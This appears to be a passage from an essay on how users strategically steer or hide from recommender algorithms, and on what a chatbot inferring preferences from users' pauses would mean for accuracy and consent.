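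The researchers also told half the participants at the outset that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3 more songs within five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some immediate enjoyment to get better music later.

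People sometimes make choices to influence what a system will show them later, which is a problem for anyone who infers preferences directly from choices. A listener who wants more punk might press "like" on a punk song she dislikes. This is consistent with her preferences because she is choosing between future playlists. An observer who thinks she is choosing between songs will infer the wrong preference, however often she repeats the choice.

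*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) assumes that such behaviour is uncommon and that users will mostly pick what they like best. In Cen and colleagues' survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in their everyday lives, but the researchers got this figure by having ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and the results varied widely. The experiment itself is better evidence that people steer algorithms, at least when they have just been told how one works.

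Researchers disagree about whether steering is harmful. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a theoretical example in which users skip a few comedy videos they would enjoy, because clicking on them would mislead the platform about their tastes. Both the users and the platform end up better off. Haupt and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their model, people with minority tastes may avoid popular videos they like so that the platform doesn't mistake them for typical users. For example, a birdwatcher might skip football clips because she is afraid the platform will stop showing her bird videos. She misses football she would have enjoyed, and the platform wrongly infers that birdwatchers dislike football. This happens even though the platform in the model has exactly the same goals as its users.

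*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the majority gets good recommendations but the minority gets popular items it doesn't like if users rate items honestly. The majority can sometimes fix this by deliberately rating niche items higher than it honestly would.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms could tell people that watching universally popular videos won't affect their recommendations, or let them watch something without the system learning from it. Both ideas fit the endorsement view, because they let users decide which of their actions count, and the view that people should control what they disclose.

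### Hiding from the system

Some people want to keep a system from learning certain things about them. One participant in the music study searched for anything embarrassing only in a private browsing window, to avoid related adverts. A TikTok user interested in hiking followed no hikers there, and noted that TikTok didn't know about the interest. As with the Facebook users who held back posts, their silence didn't mean they weren't interested.

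A chilling effect occurs when people give up something harmless because others might observe it. These comments are only weak evidence of one. Researchers had asked these people about such habits, some were avoiding tedious recommendations rather than anyone's disapproval, and the person who used a private window still made the search. To measure a chilling effect, researchers would have to compare what similar people search for or write when they do and don't believe a system is recording them. Until then, the comments modestly support the view that developers should not use what people hold back.

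### When a pause becomes a message

Suppose the woman with the resignation letter learns that the chatbot uses her pauses to infer what she wants. She can now linger over the blunt draft to get a blunter letter, or hurry past it so that the chatbot won't detect that she is tempted. Her pauses used to be natural, but now she can use them to deceive the chatbot about her preferences.

This doesn't necessarily make pauses less accurate. Suppose users linger over the draft they want 73% of the time, and 40% of them start lingering on purpose after the developer announces that the chatbot is watching. If they all linger over the draft they want, accuracy rises to

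0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 84%

If half of them instead linger over the other draft to hide what they want, accuracy falls to

0.6 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 64%

From the recordings alone, the developer couldn't tell which had happened, or which users were still pausing naturally. Developers wanted pauses because they might reveal what people hadn't thought to say or preferred not to say. Even in the better case, a deliberate pause reveals only what the user chooses to convey, and she could do that more clearly by typing "make it blunter".

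People may find it harder to control their timing than their clicks. In the music experiment, participants who had heard that listening time mattered didn't significantly change their average listening time. They may have varied it more from song to song, but that effect wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But they had only five minutes to practise, and someone who uses a chatbot every day has much longer.

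Russell's framework can accommodate deliberate pauses, because assistance games allow for people who act in order to teach the machine. But a system would then have to interpret pauses as it interprets speech, by inferring what the person was trying to convey, which would remove much of the appeal of reading unexpressed behaviour. This is less of a problem for the endorsement view, which never relied on people giving signals unintentionally. On that view, a deliberate pause might even be welcome, as long as the user knows how the chatbot will interpret it.

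If developers need users' permission to record pauses, the case for recording them is weaker, because a developer who warns users can expect some of the pauses to be faked. She therefore loses less by not collecting them.

In the music experiment, people skipped and rated songs less often when they thought the data would be used to study the general population's taste than when they expected it to shape their own recommendations. This suggests that volunteers who agree to a recording may behave more naturally if it won't affect how their own chatbot responds to them, though they would still know that someone was watching.
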